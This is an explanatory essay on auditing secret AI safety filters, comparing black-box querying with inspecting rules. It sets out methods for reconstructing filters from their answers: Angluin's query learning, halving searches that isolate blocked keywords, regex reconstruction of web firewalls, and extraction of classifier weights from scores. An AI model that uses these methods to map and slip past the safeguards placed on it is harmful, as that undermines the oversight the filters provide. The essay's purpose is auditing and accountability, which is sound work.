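# Can Black-Box Querying Substitute for Inspecting a Safety Filter's Rules?

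## What a safety filter is and what counts as its rules

A safety filter, or guardrail, checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system and allows, blocks or changes them. Companies use filters on chatbots, coding assistants and image generators to prevent abuse, to keep personal data from leaking, and sometimes to stop a bot from discussing a competitor's products. Many vendors keep their filters' rules secret, so customers, researchers and regulators can only send inputs and see what the filter blocks. A query is one input and the decision the filter returns. Whether enough queries can replace reading the rules depends on what counts as "the rules" and on what the person sending the queries wants to find out.

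### Where the filter sits and what it consists of

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes the filter in its Bedrock service as sitting between the application and the model. Both the customer's message and the model's reply go through the filter. It can stop either one or alter it, for instance by masking a date of birth in the summary of a phone call.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, so a customer who reads "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the filter or the model produced it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the limits of outside testing, since a person who can only query the whole product cannot study its input and output filters separately. Some vendors let developers query the filter alone. AWS offers a call that runs its guardrail without a model, and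 OpenAI has a free moderation service that classifies text and images that developers submit.

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any message that contains an entry on the list. In Amazon's product, the match must be exact, an entry can have up to three words, and a customer can load up to 10,000 entries, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Each entry also has settings for whether the filter blocks a match or only reports it, and whether it checks messages, replies or both. Two filters with the same word list can therefore act differently. Customers can also turn on a profanity list that AWS keeps updating, so the words the filter checks for may change without the customer doing anything.

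A pattern describes the shape of a string. Programmers write patterns as regular expressions, a notation in which one line can describe "sixteen digits, with or without a space after every fourth". That line matches card numbers never typed before, but it also matches a sixteen-digit parcel number. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists custom patterns of this kind in the same product as word lists, topic bans and adjustable classifiers.

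Harassment has no fixed vocabulary or form, so vendors catch it with a classifier, a model that gives each message a score, usually between 0 and 1. The filter blocks messages that score above a set threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how such classifiers are trained. People collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the classifier on the labels. The classifier never receives the policy text. It learns whatever features happen to distinguish the safe examples from the unsafe ones. Vendors therefore have to retrain it when they change the policy, but they can make the filter stricter or looser under the same policy by moving the threshold.

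The models that OpenAI released with that post work differently. They take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still sort content more accurately, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

Large products layer these forms. OpenAI's September 2026 account of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or computer security, followed by a slower model that reads a policy, places Astra's responses in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor Astra's activations (the numbers it computes while it writes) and pause the reply while a separate check runs.

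Other writers sort filters by their technology. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, lists three classes: safeguard language models, programmable guardrails, and machine-learning guardrails that use no language model. *guardscope* (2026) adds guards that monitor the actions of AI agents, such as ShieldAgent, which extracts checkable rules from policy documents. For questions of secrecy, it is more useful to sort filters by how much a person would learn from seeing their rules. Anyone can read a word list and tell what it will block. A threshold of 0.7 means almost nothing without the classifier that produces the scores. The classifier itself consists of a great many numbers, and hardly anyone would learn much from reading them.

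### Policy, configuration and behaviour

The phrase "the filter's rules" can mean three things. The written policy is the vendor's statement of what the filter should allow and block. The configuration is the set of word lists, patterns, classifiers, thresholds, exemptions and instructions to a model that the filter actually uses. The behaviour is the filter's full mapping from inputs to decisions, whatever produces it. If *f*(*x*) is the decision on input *x*, the behaviour is the whole function *f*, and a query reveals its value at one point.

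A filter's configuration often differs from the policy it is meant to enforce. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how a classifier has to learn to distinguish content in scope from content out of scope, and how it errs in both directions as it learns. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back, and it kept refining the classifier afterwards. For a while, the configuration therefore blocked a lot of content that the company did not want to forbid.

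A policy can be clear and honest even though no configuration could carry it out exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string, a computable filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. A policy that forbids computer programs that run forever is clear, but mathematicians have known since Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no algorithm can sort all programs into those that stop and those that don't. A filter that catches every forbidden program must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem implies nothing about how often real filters err, and it doesn't rule out exact enforcement of a policy such as "no sixteen-digit numbers", because an algorithm can check for those.

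Two different configurations can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose configuration A blocks any message that contains "fraud" or "refund fraud", and configuration B blocks any message that contains "fraud". Every message that contains "refund fraud" also contains "fraud", so the longer entry never changes a decision, and *f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) for every input *x*. No set of queries can tell A from B, even if it includes every possible message. Likewise, if a classifier rounds its scores to one decimal place, a filter that blocks scores above 0.7 makes the same decisions as one that blocks scores of 0.8 or higher.

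A difference in rules that has no effect on a filter's current decisions can still matter once someone edits the filter. Suppose customers complain that they cannot report fraud, and the vendor deletes "fraud" from the list. Messages about refund fraud then stay blocked under A but go through under B, although the two filters behaved identically before the edit.

### What a published category list leaves out

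A safety filter's public description can omit parts of its configuration, as OpenAI's moderation service shows. OpenAI's guide for developers lists thirteen categories, such as harassment, hate, self-harm and graphic violence, and describes each in a sentence or two. For every text, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category, plus one overall flag. Some cut-off must determine which scores trigger a flag, but the guide does not give it.

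The category descriptions are no substitute for the rules themselves. The guide defines harassment as content that expresses, incites or promotes "harassing language towards any target", which does not help a reader decide whether "you people are useless" counts. OpenAI has published two definitions of the "illicit" category. The guide defines it as advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. The API reference, OpenAI's *Moderations*, adds advice that facilitates "the planning or execution of wrongdoing", which is much broader because plenty of wrongdoing is legal. Both texts describe the same service, and its scores are the same whichever one a developer has read. Both also give "how to shoplift" as an example, although that phrase is a request for advice.

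Published accuracy figures do not reveal the thresholds either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of items deserving a flag that get one. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the curve plots both across all possible thresholds. Because the area summarizes the whole curve, the threshold OpenAI uses cannot be worked out from it. Outsiders are left with little more than their own inferences. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that the cut-offs are not 0.50 and guesses that somebody tuned them by hand.

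Developers who build on the scores choose their own cut-offs. The tool described in *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation, rejects anything that OpenAI flags or that scores above 0.5, and developers can lower that number to catch borderline content. If a message scores 0.4 for harassment and OpenAI does not flag it, a shop that keeps the default lets it through, while one that lowers the cut-off to 0.3 blocks it. Both shops can truthfully show their customers the same thirteen categories. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence, which a news archive and a children's game would presumably want to treat differently.

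### An invented filter

It helps to have one filter whose rules are all in plain view. Imagine a vendor that supplies a customer-service chatbot to several hundred businesses, its clients, and puts a single filter in front of it. To keep things simple, the filter checks only what customers type. It runs these steps in order:

1. If the message contains one particular person's name, block it.
2. If the message comes from an account belonging to one particular client, allow it.
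3. If the message contains any of the 1,000 terms on a blocklist, block it.
4. If the message contains a string that fits the card-number pattern, block it.
5. If a classifier for abusive language gives the message a score above 0.7, block it.
6. Otherwise, allow it.

The vendor's written policy covers abuse and payment data but does not mention the name or the exemption. The filter's decision depends on the sender's account as well as the words, so each input is a message paired with an account. An auditor who tries a million messages from one account has not tested how the filter treats other accounts.

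The invented vendor's filter is realistic. Its blocklist of 1,000 terms is a tenth of what AWS allows. Exemptions for favoured accounts are common, and the largest vendors differ from the invented one mainly in announcing theirs. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations a more permissive configuration through its access programmes. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, the model completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent under the configuration for approved defenders. Anthropic released a single model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

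The blocked name has a precedent too. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever it tried to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and fixed the error. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still triggered it, including that of the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and that OpenAI did not explain why. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, journalists looked for the reason by testing the names of other authors cited alongside Zittrain in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Those names went through, as did the name of a man who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Users had found the block without special access, and further queries could rule out some guesses about its cause but did not reveal it.

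### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues take some of their terms for access from software testing and add one of their own. Black-box access only lets an auditor send queries and see the answers. With the invented filter, the auditor types a message and learns whether it got through. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings. The auditor might see that the classifier scored the message at 0.74, or that step 4 blocked it. White-box access lets the auditor see the whole system, including the 1,000 terms, the pattern, the threshold, the classifier's weights, and the gradients that show how a small change in the input would move the score. Outside-the-box access, their own term, covers information about how the vendor built and deployed the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. In the invented case, it would include the email in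 which somebody asked for the name to go on the list, if there was one.

The scheme suits neural networks better than it suits filters. A word list has no weights or gradients, and the file that holds it is both the mechanism and the documentation. Access granted in practice can also span the scheme's categories. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, received "extensive grey box access" to that model's safeguards. This included live classifier labels and the policy-reading monitor's reasoning, which fit the term reasonably well. It also included the exact wording of the policy, which seems closer to outside-the-box information under Casper and colleagues' definitions.

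For most purposes, the important distinction is between querying a filter and inspecting it. Inspection, in the broad sense, means reading anything that queries leave hidden: the written policy, the configuration, the model's internals or the vendor's records. People disagree about how much inspection a good audit needs.

### Four things an audit may be for

An auditor may want to predict whether the filter will block a new message. Auditors usually do this by building a surrogate, a copy of the filter based on its answers to queries. They measure the surrogate's success by its fidelity, which is how often the surrogate *g* and the filter *f* make the same decision on a stated set of inputs. If the inputs come from a distribution *D*, such as last month's customer messages, fidelity is the probability that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for an *x* drawn at random from *D*.

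Estimating error rates is a different job. Over-blocking means blocking what the policy allows, and under-blocking means letting through what it forbids. Let *P* be the set of inputs that the policy forbids. The two rates are then

over-blocking = Pr[*f*(*x*) = block | *x* ∉ *P*]

under-blocking = Pr[*f*(*x*) = allow | *x* ∈ *P*]

Querying a filter shows its behavior, *f*, but not its written policy, *P*. An auditor can measure how often the filter blocks without seeing the policy, but she needs a standard to call any of those blocks a mistake. If the vendor won't share its standard, she has to use her own. Her results then show how well the filter meets her standard, which may be what a buyer wants, but the vendor may disagree with her about what the filter was supposed to do.

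Identifying the rules means recovering the configuration itself. As the "refund fraud" example shows, queries can at best narrow the possibilities to a group of configurations that all behave alike. Choosing among them requires some other kind of evidence.

Finally, someone may want certification that the filter contains no forbidden rule, such as a hidden exemption or an entry that singles out a private individual. This is a claim about every input, or about every line of the configuration, so a single counterexample disproves it. Casper and colleagues observe that a finite number of queries can guarantee nothing about a black-box system unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

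The name rule in the invented filter shows how much these jobs differ. Suppose one customer message in a million contains the name. A surrogate that reproduces everything except that rule has a fidelity of at least 99.9999 per cent. The policy allows the name, so the rule adds about one in a million to the over-blocking rate, which is too little for a buyer to notice. The rule therefore hardly matters to someone who wants predictions or error rates. But someone trying to identify the rules would have missed one of the five, and a certificate that the filter singles out no individual would be false.

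### The substitution argument

Vendors keep their rules secret partly because people could use them to get around the filter. For this reason, OpenAI leaves details "potentially useful to attackers" out of its public account of Astra's safeguards. Vendors also regard the rules as trade secrets, which an audit could leak to competitors.

A vendor with these worries will naturally prefer querying to inspection, and some have said so. In 2021 Google, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, maintained that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as its example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. Google's sentence leaves the reasons unstated, but one can set out what it would take for such a position to be right. Call the result the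 substitution argument:

1. The filter answers auditors as it answers users, now and later.
2. Affordable queries cover the inputs that matter.
3. Behaviour is all the buyer needs to know.
4. Auditors are permitted to ask.

Therefore, querying can replace inspection.

The argument deserves serious consideration. When a classifier does the filtering, even its makers normally find out what it does by running it. AWS tells customers to try different settings in a test window and see whether the results suit them. The chatbot's customers encounter the filter only through its decisions, so a configuration file that looks perfect is little help to someone whose harmless question was blocked.

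Each premise is necessary, though. The premise includes the words "now and later" because filters change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so a test from March describes the filter only as it was in March. Besides such innocent changes, the premise has to exclude manipulation, in which a vendor gives auditors different answers from those ordinary users get. Step 2 of the invented filter already lets one client's accounts through, and a vendor could write a similar step for accounts it knows belong to auditors.

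The inputs that queries must cover depend on the task. Estimating error rates on ordinary traffic requires common inputs, and a random sample will contain plenty of them. Certifying that no forbidden rule exists requires covering rare inputs too, because such a rule might be triggered by only one name in the world. The same queries and answers can therefore be enough for a buyer estimating error rates but not for a regulator checking for forbidden rules.

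The premise that a buyer needs to know only how the filter behaves is the easiest to accept without noticing. It holds for a shop that only wants few complaints this quarter. It is much less plausible for a shop that wants to know what the filter will do after the next edit, or why it blocks a customer's name and whether the vendor intended that.

Black-box testing also depends on what testers are permitted to do. A contract can forbid automated testing, a rate limit can stretch a week's work over a year, and some inputs are off limits to everyone. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known child sexual abuse material to its moderation service, so outsiders who follow the rule cannot measure how the service responds to such material.

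## What can be learned from a filter's answers

Auditors can learn a great deal about a filter's rules if the rules have a simple form, the filter treats auditors like everyone else, and nobody limits what they may send. Computer scientists have studied this problem, called query learning, since the 1980s, and researchers later applied their methods to search engines, web firewalls and commercial classifiers.

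### Two kinds of question

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) describes a learner who tries to identify an unknown set by questioning someone who knows it. For an auditor studying a filter, the set is all the messages the filter blocks. In a membership query, the auditor asks whether the filter blocks a particular message. In an equivalence query, she proposes a description of the whole set and is either told that it is correct or given a counterexample, a message it classifies wrongly.

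A learner who can make both membership and equivalence queries can recover a long list of keyword rules exactly. Suppose each rule is a combination of words, and the filter blocks any message that contains every word of at least one combination. (Logicians call this a monotone formula in disjunctive normal form.) The learner first guesses that the filter blocks nothing. An equivalence query then gives her a message that it does block, such as "my lawyer wants a refund today". She deletes one word and sends the rest. If the filter still blocks the message, she leaves the word out; otherwise she puts it back. After trying every word, she might be left with "lawyer refund", which is a complete rule because the filter would not block either word alone. She adds the rule to her description, asks again whether the description is right, and uses the next counterexample to find the next rule.

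For *m* combinations over a vocabulary of *n* words, Angluin shows that this takes at most *m* + 1 equivalence queries and *mn* membership queries. The learner only has to try deleting words that are in the counterexample, so it often needs far fewer membership queries. With 1,000 combinations and counterexamples of up to 100 words, the learner needs at most 100,000 membership queries. Trying every possible set of words would be infeasible, since even a vocabulary of 50 words allows more than a quadrillion sets.

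Angluin's 1987 algorithm does something similar for finite-state rules, which include many of the patterns that filters use. A program can check such a rule by reading a message one character at a time and tracking which of a fixed number of states it has reached. For example, a simplified card-number rule might block any message with sixteen digits in a row. The program needs to store only the length of the current run of digits, from 0 to 16, so the rule has seventeen states.

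The learner can't see the states, but she can tell when two beginnings of a message lead to different ones. The filter blocks "abc1" followed by fifteen digits but allows "hello" followed by the same digits, so the two beginnings must lead to different states. No continuation separates "abc" from "hello", so they lead to the same state. The learner records beginnings and continuations in a table, fills it in with membership queries, and builds a machine from the rows that differ. She then proposes the machine in an equivalence query, and any counterexample means she has missed a state. The work grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

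The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes on this algorithm, calls the party who answers both questions the teacher. An auditor with black-box access has no such teacher, because a moderation service returns decisions on messages but cannot check a description of itself. To answer an equivalence query, somebody has to compare the description with the entire filter, which normally means reading the configuration. The vendor could do this, but the auditor would then be relying on the vendor's inspection.

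Angluin proves that for some families of keyword rules, each with only 21 combinations over 40 words, a learner who gets no counterexamples may need more than a million queries to find the right list. As a partial substitute for the equivalence query, she suggests testing the description on random messages. If the filter's decision on one of them contradicts the description, that message serves as a counterexample; otherwise, the learner accepts the description.

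Suppose the learner will tolerate a description that is wrong about a share ε of messages, and a probability δ of ending up with something worse. Before she accepts her *i*-th description, it has to agree with the filter on

*q*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

random messages, rounded up. A description that is wrong about more than ε of messages survives *q* random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*q*</sup>. The formula keeps that probability below δ/2 for the first description, δ/4 for the second, and so on, and these add up to no more than δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first description needs 3,689 messages and the tenth needs 9,928.

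That is feasible, but the learner no longer knows that her description is exact. She has good reason to think it agrees with the filter on 99.9 per cent of messages like the ones she sampled, though she can still miss a rule that such messages almost never trigger.

### Finding the trigger in a blocked message

An auditor who already has a blocked message is in a better position, because the message serves as a counterexample. Suppose it has 1,024 words and the filter blocked it because of a single word. The auditor sends the first half. If the filter blocks it, the trigger is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the second half. She keeps splitting the half that contains the trigger until one word is left.

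| Query | Words sent | Decision | Words that may contain the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | allow | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | block | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | allow | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | block | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | allow | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | allow | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | allow | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | block | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | allow | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | allow | 700 |

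Each query halves the number of candidates, so ten queries are enough for 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) words. An eleventh, containing word 700 alone, would confirm the result. Sending the words one at a time could take a thousand queries. A message twice as long requires only one more query.

Simple halving fails if the filter blocks a combination of words. Suppose it blocks messages containing both "lawyer" and "refund", which are words 100 and 900 of the message. Each half goes through on its own. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), a study of Chinese search platforms by a research group at the University of Toronto, uses a search that can find such combinations. The researchers would first look for the shortest opening stretch of the message that the filter blocks. It ends at word 900, so "refund" must be part of the trigger. They would then test "refund" by itself. Since it goes through,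 they would search the earlier words for the shortest opening stretch that the filter blocks when "refund" follows. That stretch ends with "lawyer". The whole search takes a little over twenty queries.

The real method works on characters, so researchers do not need to know where words begin and end, which is useful for Chinese because it puts no spaces between words. Researchers also have to handle overlapping keywords and messages that contain several triggers. Xiong and Knockel developed the algorithm in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (2019) for the chat service WeChat, where restrictions on registering accounts had made testing difficult. They found subtle flaws in the earlier method, and their replacement needed about a tenth as many messages, with an average of 35.47 per news article compared with 342.72, according to a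 research summary by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software.

Isolating a trigger can also correct a mistaken explanation. According to Citizen Lab, the microblogging site Weibo restricted searches for the English word "potato" because it contains "pot", a slang term for marijuana. But a journalist noticed the restriction in 2022, shortly after a public argument between Xi Jinping and Justin Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname means "little potato", so the two seemed obviously connected. An auditor who tests only whole words can easily make the same mistake with a safety filter.

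### Sixty thousand rules from Chinese search platforms

*Missing Links* covers eight platforms, including the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing, the shopping site Jingdong, and Weibo. Some tell users when they have blocked a search. Others just show no results, which could also mean that no page matches. To tell the two apart, the researchers built searches that should always return results. On Bing, for instance, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the text they were testing. If nothing came back, the text must have triggered a block. They used similar searches to detect a milder restriction, in which a platform shows results only from approved sources such as state media or verified accounts.

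The researchers still needed texts that were likely to trigger rules. In October 2022 they tried the names of 18,863 people with popular Wikipedia articles, and found that 1,054 of them were censored on at least one platform. In February 2023 they turned to a database of 505,903 keywords from thousands of blocklists previously found on Chinese platforms. They joined the keywords into one text and sent it in pieces as long as each platform allowed, so a single search that went through could show that several keywords were allowed. When a platform blocked a piece, they isolated the trigger. They found 60,774 different rules this way.

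The researchers repeated each isolation twice, waiting an hour before each repeat, because platforms sometimes gave inconsistent answers. They suspected that some of a platform's servers had slightly different blocklists. After these checks, they could say that a particular combination of characters caused a block, a much stronger finding than a statistical association between a topic and blocked searches.

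The answers also showed that the number of rules can be a misleading measure of how much a filter censors. Baidu had 559 rules for restricting results that contained the character 习, Xi Jinping's surname, while Bing had only one. By that count, Baidu would seem far stricter about Xi, but Bing's single rule covered every search containing the character. The researchers therefore estimated how many web pages each rule would match, and by this measure Bing censored political and religious subjects more broadly than Baidu.

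They also recovered some information about the order of the lists, which seems entirely internal to the filter. When a search contains a restricted term, Baidu shows results only from a set of approved sites, and different terms can have different sets. When the researchers combined two such terms in one search, the same term determined the approved sites regardless of which term came first. This fits a program that goes down a list of rules and stops at the first match. If Baidu's filter works this way, repeated comparisons could show which of two rules is higher on the list, as long as the rules lead to different results.

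But the 60,774 rules are only those the researchers managed to trigger, and they had no copy of the platforms' own lists to check them against. In January 2023 they also began testing articles from sixteen news feeds, and by 2 April they had found 4,438 further rules on Sogou alone. Some referred to events of that year, such as the United States shooting down a Chinese balloon in February, so the platforms had presumably just added them. For many others, Citizen Lab could not tell whether the rule was new or the earlier tests had missed it.

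Some answers also contradicted the researchers' assumption that any text containing a blocked keyword would be blocked. On Jingdong, the character for "gun" was blocked, a two-character string ending with it was not, and a three-character string ending with those two was. Bing had a few similar anomalies. Rules that block only an exact phrase are also hard to find, because the method identifies a trigger by testing longer texts that contain it. Citizen Lab saw Weibo block one hashtag while allowing longer hashtags that began with it, and warned that the method would often miss such rules.

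Later studies extended this work. Citizen Lab's *Li Keqiang* (2023) tracked how search censorship changed on seven of the platforms after the former premier's death. *Lost in Translation* (2024) examined five translation services and found 11,634 rules, according to Lantern. Comparing how the services handled original texts and translations also showed where they applied their filters. Alibaba and Bing checked only the text users entered. Baidu and Tencent applied the same rules to the translation as well, and Youdao had separate rules for each.

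*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) studies the chatbots Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, and finds that they still rely on old blocking techniques. Besides the chatbots' visible answers, the researchers had evidence that an ordinary auditor can't count on. The servers sometimes sent a nearly complete reply to the user's device before the service withdrew it, which helped show at what stage the blocking happened.

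Blocking was much more predictable at the input stage than at the output stage. Lantern reports that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions at the input stage in all five rounds of testing. Of 349 questions that led to blocking at the output stage, only 29 did so in every round. A chatbot can word its reply differently each time, which probably explains much of the variation.

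A search for triggers is less reliable when the filter's answers vary randomly, but repeating queries helps. Suppose the filter in the 1,024-word example blocks a passage containing the trigger only 80 per cent of the time, and never blocks anything else. The auditor sent the trigger in queries 2, 4 and 8, so the chance that the filter answered all three correctly is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 per cent. If she sends every passage five times and treats a single block as a sign of the trigger, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent, but she needs fifty queries instead of ten.

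### Reconstructing patterns in web filters

A word list is easier to recover than a set of patterns because each entry works on its own. Web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website, use many regular expressions. Basic regular expressions correspond to finite-state machines, so Angluin's 1987 algorithm should be able to reconstruct them.

In practice, the number of possible characters is an obstacle, because the learner has to test every character in every state to find out which state comes next. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, has more than 150,000 characters. Even for the simplified card-number rule, which has only seventeen states, this step would take over 2.5 million queries. Nearly all of them would be wasted, since every character that isn't a digit has the same effect.

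In *Back in Black* (2016), George Argyros and colleagues dealt with this by letting the learner treat groups of characters alike until an answer shows that they differ. On filters from two widely used firewall systems, ModSecurity and PHPIDS, their algorithm needed about one-fifteenth as many queries as earlier algorithms.

They also had no one to tell them where a reconstruction was wrong. But an auditor of a firewall usually has in mind some family of strings that it ought to block, so they used a formal description of that family to find strings that their reconstruction allowed. They then sent these strings to the real filter. If the filter blocked one, they used it as a counterexample to improve the reconstruction. If the filter let it through, they had found an instance of under-blocking. When a filter had no such gap, they recovered about 90 per cent of its states on average.

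The missing tenth may not matter much to an auditor who cares only about under-blocking. The test addresses her question, and she can state in advance which strings should count. But a reconstruction that passes the test could still be wrong about everything outside the family, including harmless messages that the filter blocks by mistake.

Argyros and colleagues also studied sanitizers, programs that rewrite dangerous input instead of blocking it. A website might replace the "<" sign in a comment so that browsers treat it as text, not code. Earlier learning algorithms could not represent many real sanitizers, so the researchers extended the algorithms. They then compared the sanitizers used by Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft Outlook without access to the source code.

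A sanitizer's answer often contains more information than a firewall's, and the same is true of AI filters that mask personal data. If a filter replaces a card number with asterisks, one query shows the auditor exactly which characters it matched. She doesn't have to find them by repeatedly halving the message, as she would if the filter had just refused it.

### Copying a classifier from its scores

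Classifiers have no list of triggers to find, but a simple one can be easier to copy than a pattern if it returns scores. Suppose an abuse classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and turns the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*x*<sub>*d*</sub>

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the message contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is that word's weight, and *b* is a constant. This model is called logistic regression. Anyone who sees the score *p* can compute *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each query then gives one linear equation in the *d* weights and the constant. With *d* + 1 suitable queries, the auditor can solve for all of them.

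Suppose a message with none of the weighted words scores 0.10, which makes *b* equal to ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20. Adding "idiot" raises the score to 0.60, where *z* is 0.41, so the weight of "idiot" is 2.60. Adding "useless" instead gives 0.40, so its weight is 1.79. Without having sent the two words together, the auditor can add *b* and both weights to predict a score of 0.90. If the threshold is 0.7, the filter allows each insult alone and blocks the pair.

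Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2016) described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and used it to make nearly perfect copies of models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial prediction services. They also found that extraction still works when the service withholds scores, though it takes more queries. Without scores, the filter in the example would return "allowed" for the neutral message, the one with "idiot" and the one with "useless". The auditor would learn only that each total was below a threshold she didn't know.

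To learn about the weights from such answers, the auditor has to find inputs where the decision is about to change. This is easiest when inputs can vary smoothly. For example, a spam classifier might take 100 measurements of a message, such as its share of capital letters. Starting from one allowed and one blocked input, she can repeatedly halve the distance between them, locating the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance after 20 queries. She needs 100 suitable boundary points to determine the classifier's decisions, or about 2,000 queries, compared with 101 if she sees the scores. Even then she can't recover the weights themselves, because no decision would change if the vendor doubled every weight, the constant and the threshold on *z*.

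Words do not vary smoothly, since a message either contains "useless" or it doesn't. Modern classifiers are also far more complicated than a weighted sum, so an auditor can't just solve a short set of equations. She would normally collect the filter's decisions on many messages and train a surrogate model to reproduce them. How closely the surrogate matches the filter depends on which messages she chose as well as how many. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a "rule matching" rate above 0.92 for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, but the score comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, and the researchers never saw the vendors' rules.

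An auditor has an easier job if she suspects that the vendor uses a filter model that anyone can download. She can run the likely candidates herself, find messages on which they disagree, and send those to the vendor's product. With eight candidates, three messages that each split the remaining ones in half would leave only one. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang et al., 2025) studies this kind of identification. A successful match would give the auditor the classifier's actual weights, which she could not get by training a model on the filter's decisions. She would still not know the vendor's threshold or exemptions, and the elimination goes wrong if the real filter is not among the candidates.

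### When the answers fit the wrong kind of rule

All these methods assume something about the form of the rules. Angluin explicitly assumes that the learner's language contains at least one correct description of the target. An auditor often can't be sure that this is true for a secret filter.

Suppose the auditor mistakes the insult classifier for a word list and looks for the trigger in a blocked message that contains both "useless" and "idiot". The classifier blocks the pair but allows each word alone, so her search will return the rule "useless + idiot", which the vendor never wrote. If friendly words have negative weights, adding a few could bring the score back below 0.7 and unblock the message, whereas no amount of extra text would unblock a message under a genuine keyword rule.

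Citizen Lab seems to have run into this on Bing. Besides restrictions on political searches, the researchers found four combinations for which Bing blocked all results. One consisted of the word "you" three times, followed by a vulgar phrase. The results page mentioned a compulsory "safe search" setting, and the researchers suspected they had been testing a classifier for pornography. Youdao's translation service yielded 9,414 apparent rules, according to Lantern, including more oddities such as one that required the same character six times along with several unrelated characters. These combinations reliably caused a block, but it is hard to imagine a person writing them as rules.

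When the rules are nonsensical, the auditor can at least tell that something is wrong. But a classifier might also produce sensible-looking combinations, like "useless + idiot", which she would have little reason to doubt. She could test whether adding text ever reverses a block, or whether close paraphrases get the same decision. These checks can expose a wrong assumption, but passing them does not prove the assumption right.

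### Fidelity and exact equivalence

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity on a test set of messages they did not use to train it. But a poor copy can still have high fidelity. If the filter blocks 1 per cent of customer messages, a surrogate that allows everything has a fidelity of 99 per cent. The auditor should at least report separately how often the surrogate agrees with the filter on messages that the filter blocks.

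A test of how closely a surrogate matches a filter applies only to messages like those in the test set. Suppose an auditor builds a surrogate of a customer-service filter from questions about deliveries and refunds, and it matches the filter's decisions on 10,000 new questions of the same kind. A business that sells medical equipment then starts using the chatbot. Its customers use words that hardly ever appeared in the surrogate's training messages, so the surrogate may handle their messages quite differently from the filter, even though the original test result was correct.

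Exact equivalence is a much stronger claim. It means that the surrogate and the filter agree on every possible input. A learner can establish this with equivalence queries, but random tests can only make a large disagreement unlikely. Even exact equivalence would not show which of the two "fraud" lists a vendor uses. Angluin's procedure for keyword rules returns "fraud" alone for both, because it deletes every word that makes no difference.

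Neural surrogates are even further from the original's rules. An auditor who trains one can read its weights and trace its decisions, but this only shows her how her copy works. Two networks can agree on nearly every test message while relying on different features of the text. If the surrogate blocks a complaint because of the word "useless", the auditor can use further queries to test whether the vendor's filter also responds to that word.

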